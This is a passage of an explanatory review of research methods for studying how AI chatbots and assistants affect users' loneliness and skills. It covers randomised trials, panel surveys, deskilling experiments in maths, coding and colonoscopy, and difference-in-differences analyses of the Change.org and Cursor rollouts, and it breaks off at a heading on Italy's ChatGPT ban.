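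Three of the four primary outcomes showed no significant difference between the flattering and neutral versions: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above the average person. Satisfaction with social life was a preregistered exploratory measure, not a primary outcome. It deserves testing in another trial, particularly because reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 400 people per arm and this trial had about 340.

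The control group completed only the first and last surveys, so the weekly measures cannot be compared with those of people who did not use a chatbot. The difference in social satisfaction could therefore mean that flattery made people less satisfied, that the neutral version made them more satisfied, or both.

### Panel surveys and reverse causation

Trials of a few weeks may end before a slow effect is large enough to detect. Panel studies can last longer, but their results may reflect reverse causation. For example, a link between chatbot use and loneliness could arise because lonely people turn to chatbots rather than because chatbots make people lonely.

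In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed companion users once about their well-being. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This pattern could arise because seeking support from companions lowers well-being or because people with lower well-being are more likely to seek it.

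Following the same people allows a different comparison. The invented figures below show three people's weekly hours with a companion chatbot and their loneliness scores out of 100.

| Person | Hours in March | Loneliness in March | Hours in June | Loneliness in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Ben | 4 | 50 | 5 | 48 |
| Cara | 7 | 70 | 8 | 68 |

In both months, people who use the chatbot more are lonelier, by almost seven points for each extra hour. But each person became two points less lonely after adding an hour of use. A survey in March alone would have suggested harm, while the change within each person suggests a small benefit. Tracking change removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as Cara living alone, but not of events between surveys. Loneliness might have fallen in June because of better weather, or a break-up might make someone both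 lonelier and more inclined to use a chatbot.

Researchers can also test whether use at one survey predicts a later change in loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts a later change in use. Folk and Dunn (2026) tested both in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, with more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries. They surveyed people four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, which describes the study as exploratory.

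The result depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The evidence that disconnected people seek out chatbots is therefore at least as good as the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

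*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of dedicated companion users, but its findings are less certain than its title suggests. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those using them more at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The subtitle says that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction".

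However, use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once the researchers had accounted for starting well-being and later use. Instead, early use predicted later use, which was associated with well-being measured in the same survey. A breakup between the two surveys, for example, could have made someone unhappier and led them to see fewer people and talk to chatbots more. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. With a third survey, they could test whether changes in use came before changes in well-being.

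Most of the missing participants had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results using each person's estimated chance of returning, but this method depends on assumptions about why people leave and cannot account for reasons that nobody recorded.

### Why the findings differ

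The studies seem to disagree about whether chatbots relieve loneliness or worsen it, but they asked different questions.

| Study | Participants | Length | Main comparison | Result for loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults recruited online | 1 week | Answering questions only | Less lonely straight after conversations |
| Fang and colleagues | US adults recruited online | 4 weeks | Text instead of voice | Slightly less lonely with voice |
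| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults, representative by age, gender and race | 4 weeks | Distant instead of friendly versions | No lasting difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | US adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity | 3 weeks | Neutral instead of flattering version | Less satisfied with social life |
| Folk and Dunn | Adults in four countries | 1 year | More or less social use | Depends on the scale |
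| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users | About 1 year | More or less intensive use | Lower well-being with heavier later use |

How beneficial a chatbot appears can depend on what it is compared with. In an earlier experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a human stranger (6.8 versus 7.1 points), while doing nothing increased it by 4.9 points. Over a longer period, a chatbot may do worse than a stranger. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which people texted either a chatbot or a randomly chosen person every day, and the human contact relieved loneliness more. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The same review cites a six-week study in which a companion designed for wellness improved students'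 well-being compared with students who did not receive it.

The right comparison depends on what users would otherwise do with the time. A housebound person with few visitors might spend the evening alone, while a student might have dinner with friends. A comparison group that uses no AI is also becoming hard to find. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

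The participants also differ. The trials mostly recruited ordinary adults and paid them to talk to a chatbot they had not chosen. The Character.AI panel accepted only people who had used the service for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. That excluded people who had tried it and stopped after a week, and people who might start using it in a crisis. A trial in the general population might find no average effect even if the chatbot harmed a small group of isolated users.

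A one-week study may capture the pleasure of novelty, which faded within a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A year-long study allows time for harm to develop, but participants may also move house, fall in love or lose a job during that time, and researchers have to separate the effects of those events from the effects of the chatbot.

### What people's answers measure

All of these studies rely mainly on self-reports. This is reasonable for a feeling like loneliness, but people's answers can change for other reasons. For example, the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured rose mostly in the final week. Participants rated the statement that they felt sad because their conversations "are finished this week". In the first three weeks this meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant losing the chatbot altogether, so part of the increase may reflect the different situation rather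 than stronger attachment.

People can also change the standard they judge by. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the flattering model spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them, but were less satisfied with their social lives. Their friends may have behaved as usual but seemed worse in comparison with a chatbot that always agreed. If so, the lower rating reflects a real change in how users see their friends, but isn't evidence that the friendships became less supportive.

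A scale's reliability also affects how many people a trial needs. If half of the variation in answers to a single question is random noise, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations will look like 0.14, and researchers will need 800 people per arm instead of 400. Longer questionnaires reduce the noise, but scores on a very stable one may be slow to reflect change. Folk and Dunn describe their broader measure of connection as more stable, which could be one reason chatbot use did not predict it.

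Participants who know what a study is about may give the answers they think researchers want. Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to use an AI assistant for social and emotional purposes for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. But one suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the assistant, so participants could easily guess why they were asked about attachment. They also rated the assistant the researchers gave them, whereas the comparison group rated AI in general. The increase shows that people can come to report attachment when researchers encourage it, but it is weak evidence of what happens without that encouragement.

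People may also behave differently when they know they are being watched. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded participants that the research team could read their conversations. Someone who might otherwise confide in a chatbot about an affair or a drinking problem would have good reason not to do so in such a study, so effects that depend on private disclosure could look weaker than they are. Answering questions can also affect participants. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt caring and supportive, which could explain why loneliness fell in their control group. A control group should therefore answer the same questions as often as the chatbot group.

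Researchers can reduce some of these problems by hiding which version of a model people have, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, but people given no chatbot will know they don't have one. Researchers can also observe behaviour. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had used the model only once, and those who said goodbye had reported more sadness about the conversations ending. Some may only have been polite, but they used their own time to say goodbye, which makes the choice harder to dismiss than a questionnaire rating.

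Phone records or reports from friends could provide a similar check on how much time people spend with others, but neither directly measures loneliness. Skill loss is easier to verify because researchers can test users without the assistant.

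## Testing what people can still do without the assistant

Researchers have to take the assistant away to find out whether people have lost a skill, because a pupil who copies its answers can score as well as one who understands them. In an unassisted test, people who have used an assistant for a while do similar tasks without it, and researchers compare their results with those of people who never had it.

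*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses *Y* for the work a person produces with the assistant and *K* for what the person can do alone. Learning is the change in *K* from before a period of use (*K*₀) to after it (*K*₁). Logs from general-purpose assistants contain a great deal of information about *Y* but almost none about *K*.

### How output can rise while skill falls

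Practice is slower and harder when people have to recall a rule or find their own mistakes, but they often remember what they learn for longer. Psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". An assistant that removes them can improve people's current work while reducing what they learn from it.

A simple model shows how this adds up. Let *S* be a person's skill, from 0 to 100. Each month the person forgets a share *f* of it, and practice adds *p* points if the person does all the work. If the assistant does a share *a* of the work, then:

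*S* next month = *S* − *fS* + *p*(1 − *a*)

Suppose *f* is 10% and *p* is 8. People who do all their own work end up at a skill of *p*/*f* = 80, where practice replaces exactly what they forget. If the assistant does three quarters of the work, practice adds only 2 points a month and they end up at 20. The table applies these invented numbers to two kinds of caseworker at the benefits office.

| Month | Experienced, works alone | Experienced, uses assistant | New, works alone | New, uses assistant |
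|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 80 | 74 | 26 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 64 | 36 | 20 |
| 6 | 80 | 52 | 48 | 20 |
| 12 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 20 |

If the assistant lets everyone produce work that scores 85, the office's output improves from the first day. After six months, the experienced caseworker who uses it has lost 28 points of skill. The new caseworker has lost nothing, so comparing her with her own first day would show no harm. She is 28 points behind a new colleague who works alone, but only a direct comparison of the two would show it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" only for experts who get worse and calls the beginner's problem "never-skilling".

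An assistant can also make practice more effective. If its explanations raise *p* from 8 to 12 and it does only a quarter of the work, practice adds 9 points a month and skill rises towards 90. The model cannot predict which of these outcomes is more common.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. One group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?".

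After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve without it. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Effect (*d*) | Skipped, after AI and never had AI |
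|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a pretest before anyone had help. Exclusions were then similar in both groups, and the effect was less than half as large.

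In each experiment, the gap in skip rates was about half the gap in solve rates. If people could have solved the extra problems they skipped, up to half of the apparent loss of ability was a loss of effort. Participants were paid the same whatever they scored, so they had little reason to persist once they lost the assistant.

In the second experiment, people with GPT-5 also reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly requested answers later solved 65% of the test problems, and the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This suggests that hints are safer, but people chose how to use the model, so the groups may have already differed. The remaining 12% said they had not used it, and they solved 89%. Neither they nor the control group had help, so the gap between them probably reflects who chose not to use the model. The three pretest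 problems were easy and may not have identified the strongest participants.

The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles with phases before, during and after access to AI. Working alone afterwards, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

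### A plain chatbot and a tutor in Turkish schools

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising the kind of help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that did so with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. All the pupils then sat an exam without help.

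Practice marks were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor group had no statistically detectable deficit.

This is stronger evidence about design than Liu and colleagues' comparison of hints and answers, because pupils did not choose which version they used. But GPT Tutor only avoided harm. Its users more than doubled their practice marks, then did roughly as well on the exam as pupils with a textbook. Judged by practice marks alone, both chatbots would have looked beneficial.

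### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, and a random half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

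The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz (*d* = 0.74, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.3). It was not significantly faster at the tasks on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In an exploratory breakdown by type of question, the largest gap was in finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs when checking an assistant's code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

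Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
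| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are far too small to rank, and more curious programmers may have asked more questions. The pattern is still plausible, because the people in the first and last rows all let the assistant write the code, but the two in the last row then spent time working out what it did.

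In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, which may not be enough. If people in a control group secretly use AI during the test, their scores rise and the assistant looks more harmful than it is.

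### When an assistant improves learning

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result for supervised students. In its trial, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes in proctored computer labs to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI then scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on an unaided test than those who weren't. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

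Most students with access used ChatGPT, and they asked it to explain concepts more often than to draft text. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The assistant mainly replaced drafting, while the test covered facts and concepts. In the Turkish trial, students could have GPT Base solve the same kind of problem that appeared on the exam. An assistant is more likely to reduce a skill when it replaces practice of that skill, as the model also predicts.

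An assistant can even help people practise a skill. Fan describes a trial in which 968 adults practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Contractor and Reyes pooled their own estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average mixes plain chatbots with purpose-built tutors, so it doesn't predict what will happen when a school gives its pupils ChatGPT.

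Students with and without AI rated their knowledge almost identically after the session even though their test scores differed, so self-assessment alone would not have shown the benefit.

Most of these tests took place within minutes of the practice. An exception in Fan's review is a trial with 120 students, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Evidence over longer periods comes from studies without random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of relying on AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite contests. Those contests may select for people who use AI to practise more effectively, or for people with more talent.

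In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. They compared how marks changed for pupils who started using AI and for those who never did. After six months of use, homework marks were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Marks in monthly closed-book exams fell only slightly in the first month, but by 20% within six months. The full loss on high school and university entrance exams took about two years to appear. About four fifths of users finished their homework so quickly, and with such high marks, that they were probably copying. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

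The size of the loss is hard to believe. A fall of 20% here equals 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured against the spread of marks within one subject. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the Turkish fall of 17% was only 0.19 standard deviations. The pupils in China also chose when to start using AI and later reported the date themselves. Some may have started copying homework as they lost interest in school, in which case their exam marks would have fallen anyway. The gradual decline is the more useful finding, because it suggests that tests on the day of practice can miss a loss that grows over time.

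### The Polish endoscopists

None of these studies tested whether established experts lose a skill. The best-known evidence that they do comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. That study involved image-recognition software that marks possible growths on live video from the bowel, not an assistant built on a language model.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how 19 experienced doctors performed without the software before and after four centres introduced it into routine use. In the three months before the launch, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 procedures, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result surprised Romańczyk, who suggested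 over-reliance on AI as part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025).

The study compared two periods and did not randomise the introduction of the software, so anything else that changed could explain the fall. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study ran from September to March, so the two periods fell in different seasons. The mix of patients may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors might find less.

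Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that most of the doctors found fewer adenomas, which makes it less likely that a few individuals caused the result. They also said the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate in the first period will usually move back towards its average in the second.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that the software changed how doctors work but call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors may scan each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The detection rate would not show an improvement in that judgement. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately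 and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

In a reply published with that letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials. They also noted that deskilling could distort trials of the software. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI was introduced, and now find them in 28% with it and 22% without it. A trial started now would show a six-point improvement from the software, although patients are no better off than before.

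A separate Norwegian trial, which began in 2021, found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detection aid. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

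| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a lasting fall of more than about five points. But they had not found more polyps with the aid switched on, possibly because some of them disliked it and paid it little attention, which would also make them unlikely to lose skill because of it. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss of skill, and some performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

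The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with such software performed better later, but they studied only six doctors. The evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak.

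### What a lower score can mean

A drop in performance measured minutes after the assistant is removed may not last. The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments had presumably learned fractions years before, and 15 minutes with GPT-5 is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. Those who used the assistant had also missed a warm-up that the control group had, and they may have resented losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

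It also matters whether people lost a skill or never acquired it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had no prior knowledge of Trio, and the Turkish pupils were still learning that term's topics. Experts whose skill has faded may need only regular practice, as pilots get in a simulator. Beginners may need to learn the task before they get an assistant that can do it. The graduate student who forgot how to set up a data frame in R seems to have lost a skill, but nobody had tested that student beforehand.

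Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. In the model, the experienced caseworker's work is worth 85 with the assistant but, after six months, only 52 without it. If the assistant is unavailable for a share *q* of the time, her average is 85(1 − *q*) + 52*q*. When *q* is below about 15%, that is higher than the 80 she would have achieved by always working alone, so an office with a reliable assistant could reasonably accept the loss of skill.

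However, the figure of 85 may depend on her skill. If the assistant makes mistakes that only a competent caseworker can catch, the quality of assisted work will fall as her skill does. People also need some skills to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but pupils who never master them will struggle with algebra.

### A year of tests, then retraining

Existing studies don't show whether losses grow, how long they last or how easily people recover. Fan proposes much of the design needed to find out: a test before anyone uses the assistant, later tests without the assistant that include unfamiliar problems, and random assignment to different kinds of help. She recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would require thousands of participants. AI researchers have paid the subject little attention. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and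 Søgaard, 2026) found no papers on deskilling in a search of leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025.

A trial could recruit both new and experienced workers and randomly assign them to an assistant that gives answers, one that gives hints, or none. Participants would take a supervised test without AI at the start and every three months for a year. Some should take only the first and last tests, because taking tests is practice and might protect the skill being measured. Each test would use new questions, and participants would know the date in advance. Paying half the participants, chosen at random, for each correct answer would show how much of any gap in scores came from lack of effort.

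After the final test, everyone would work without an assistant for two months and then take the test again. The model above treats relearning like learning for the first time, but people usually recover a forgotten skill faster than they first acquired it. The retraining phase could therefore help distinguish between explanations that predict similar scores at the end of the year.

| Explanation | Tests during the year | After two months of retraining |
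|---|---|---|
| People try less hard without the assistant | Scores are lower from early on, and payment narrows the gap | The gap closes within days or weeks |
| Experienced people lose the skill | They gradually fall below their own starting scores | They recover quickly |
| New people never acquire it | They stay near their starting scores while the group without AI improves | They improve only as fast as other beginners |
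| People move their effort to other skills | Scores fall on the old task but rise on others, such as checking drafts | The old skill returns, perhaps at some cost to the new ones |

The trial should also test everyone with the assistant available, including the group that had worked without it. If people who kept their skills catch more of the assistant's errors, those skills are still useful. If they do no better than the others, the employer has less reason to pay for retraining.

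## Using rollouts, bans and outages as natural experiments

A trial of that kind would take more than a year and need an employer willing to withhold the assistant from some staff. Companies and governments sometimes create a similar comparison by accident, such as when a company launches a tool in one country before another or a regulator bans it for a month. If the reason for the timing or the ban has nothing to do with the outcome, researchers can treat the event as a natural experiment and compare people who had access with people who did not.

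### Difference-in-differences

The two groups usually differ before the event, so researchers compare how much each changed. Suppose one benefits office, North, adopts the assistant in July and another, South, does not. The table shows wrong decisions per 1,000 claims.

| | April–June | July–September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (assistant from July) | 20 | 27 | +7 |
| South (no assistant) | 26 | 30 | +4 |
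| North minus South | −6 | −3 | +3 |

If we compared North only with its own past, we would attribute all seven extra errors to the assistant. The assistant would seem to prevent three errors if we compared the two offices only after July. The difference-in-differences estimate is North's change minus South's, 7 − 4 = 3 extra errors. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as South's harder claims, and anything that affects both offices equally, such as a new benefit rule in July.

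When the data cover many offices and months, researchers usually fit what economists call a two-way fixed-effects regression: *Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *τD*ᵢₜ + error. Here *Y*ᵢₜ is the error rate of office *i* in month *t*, *α*ᵢ is that office's usual level, *λ*ₜ is the change common to all offices that month, *D*ᵢₜ is 1 when the office has the assistant and 0 otherwise, and *τ* is the assistant's effect on the error rate.

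The estimate of 3 is correct only if North's error rate would also have risen by 4 without the assistant. Researchers cannot test this parallel-trends assumption directly, because it concerns something that did not happen, but they can check whether the two offices' error rates moved in parallel before the launch. If North's rate had already been rising by 3 more per quarter than South's, the figures in the table would be evidence that the assistant had no effect. Researchers can also use a placebo date, repeating the calculation with data from before July as if North had adopted the assistant in January. An estimate far from zero would suggest that something other than the assistant is making the two offices' error rates diverge.

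Both checks can miss a real difference in trends if the data cover only a few noisy months, and neither can detect an event that coincides with the launch, such as two experienced caseworkers leaving North in July. People may also change their behavior before the launch. If North's staff put off difficult claims in June until the assistant arrived, the rise in errors would overstate the assistant's effect.

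### How staggered rollouts can hide growing effects

Organisations often adopt a tool at different times, which gives researchers several launches to study but creates a problem for the usual regression. Suppose every office would make 20 errors per 1,000 claims without the assistant, and that the assistant adds 2 in the first quarter after adoption and 6 in the second, as caseworkers gradually check less.

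| Office | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, adopts in quarter 2 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| B, adopts in quarter 3 | 20 | 20 | 22 |

With these two offices, the regression averages two comparisons. Between quarters 1 and 2, A's rate rises by 2 and B's stays the same, which correctly gives +2. Between quarters 2 and 3, B adopts the assistant and its rate rises by 2, while the rate in A, which the regression uses as the control, rises by 4. This comparison gives −2. The average is zero, although the assistant increased errors in every quarter in which an office used it. If A's effect had grown to 8, the estimate would be −1 and the assistant would seem to prevent errors.

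Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call the second comparison "forbidden". It would be valid if the effect stayed constant after adoption, because A's rate would then have stopped changing. But loss of skill, growing attachment and declining vigilance all build up over time, so researchers who study them with the usual regression risk missing them. Adding a third office that never adopts the assistant raises the estimate only to 2, still below the true average of 3.3, because the regression then gives no weight to A's second quarter of use, when the effect was largest.

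Borusyak and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the office and period levels only from observations without the assistant. They use those levels to predict what each adopting office would have recorded without it, subtract the prediction from the actual figure, and average the differences. With the third office as a control, the differences are 2 and 6 for office A and 2 for office B, and researchers can report the effect separately for each quarter after adoption. Without the third office, every office has the assistant in quarter 3, so researchers could estimate effects only through quarter 2.

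The method still assumes parallel trends and no anticipation. Borusyak and colleagues used it to estimate how much Americans spent from their tax rebates. The effect faded quickly, and their estimates were about half the size of earlier ones. The older method tends to understate effects that grow over time.

### A writing tool on Change.org

In October 2023 the petition website Change.org launched a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australians, apparently because of internal logistics. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used 279,131 petitions to compare changes in those three countries with changes in Australia. Their baseline was the 65 weeks before April 2023. They left out the next six months, when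 Change.org was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. Their analysis ends before Australia got the tool, so no group that already had full access serves as a control.

The tool raised the median length of petitions from 110 to 164 words and their reading level by 1.5 school grades. A measure of similarity between petitions rose by 23%. Graduate students who rated 417 petitions found those from after the launch better written and more persuasive.

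Yet the petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days, the main outcome, fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3). The share that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 points. That fall is highly significant if the researchers treat each month as a separate piece of evidence (p = 0.001), but if they treat each country as a single piece of evidence, the interval includes zero (−11.6 to 1.0). The second approach fits the design better, because Change.org gave access by country, though four countries are too few for a reliable calculation. The changes in the text are clear under both approaches, but the evidence that the tool did harm is much weaker than the evidence that it brought no large benefit.

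The main threat is that the comparison depends on Australia. Any event that affected only Australians would look like an opposite effect of the tool in the three countries with early access. For example, Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the period. If it made Australians more likely to sign petitions, the tool would seem to have reduced signatures in the early-access countries. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends differed from those of the early-access countries. Corpus and colleagues used them only in a second analysis, which compared each early-access country with a weighted mix of the late ones and gave similar results.

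They also checked whether the tool had attracted weaker writers. The number of people writing petitions did not change detectably. Among repeat writers who gained the tool between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But second petitions did worse in every group, and the extra fall in this group was not statistically significant.

These results measure the effect of having access to the tool, not of using it. By the final week, a classifier labelled 68% of petitions in the three countries as written by AI, but also 28% of those in Australia, where people could paste in text from ChatGPT. The estimates also include any effect on writers who ignored the tool but competed for the same signatures. Corpus and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which their data cannot separate: drafts may lack local detail, readers may distrust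 them, or people may be less inclined to share a petition they did not write themselves.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 projects that adopted Cursor on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They dated each project's adoption from its first Cursor configuration file, and most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these projects with 1,380 that did not adopt Cursor but were similar in age, programming language and recent pattern of activity, and estimated the effects with Borusyak and colleagues' method.

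Lines of code added per month rose three- to fivefold in the first month after adoption, but the gain disappeared after two months. The average gain over the whole period was 29%. Two measures of code quality worsened and did not recover within the six months the researchers plotted. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to understand, rose by 42%.

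Both quality measures are totals for a whole project, so they tend to rise as the project grows. In a second model that accounted for this growth and for each project's recent history, adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. Much of the decline in quality may therefore reflect more code rather than worse code.

He et al. also found that more complex code slowed later work. But they estimate that complexity would have to triple to cancel the gain in speed, so it cannot fully explain why the gain faded. They suspect that many developers lost interest in Cursor. The gain did last in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, but somebody was certainly working on the project in those months, which could also explain the result.

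The biggest weakness is that each team chose when to adopt Cursor, so this is not strictly a natural experiment. Suppose a team planned to build a large new feature in October and installed Cursor to help. Even without Cursor, it would have added a lot of code that month, and the project would have stayed larger and more complex afterwards, which is the same pattern the researchers found. The projects passed the test for parallel trends before adoption, but a team's plans for next month may not show up in this month's activity. Many developers in both groups probably used other AI tools too, so the estimates describe the effect of adding Cursor to existing practice.

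### Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT

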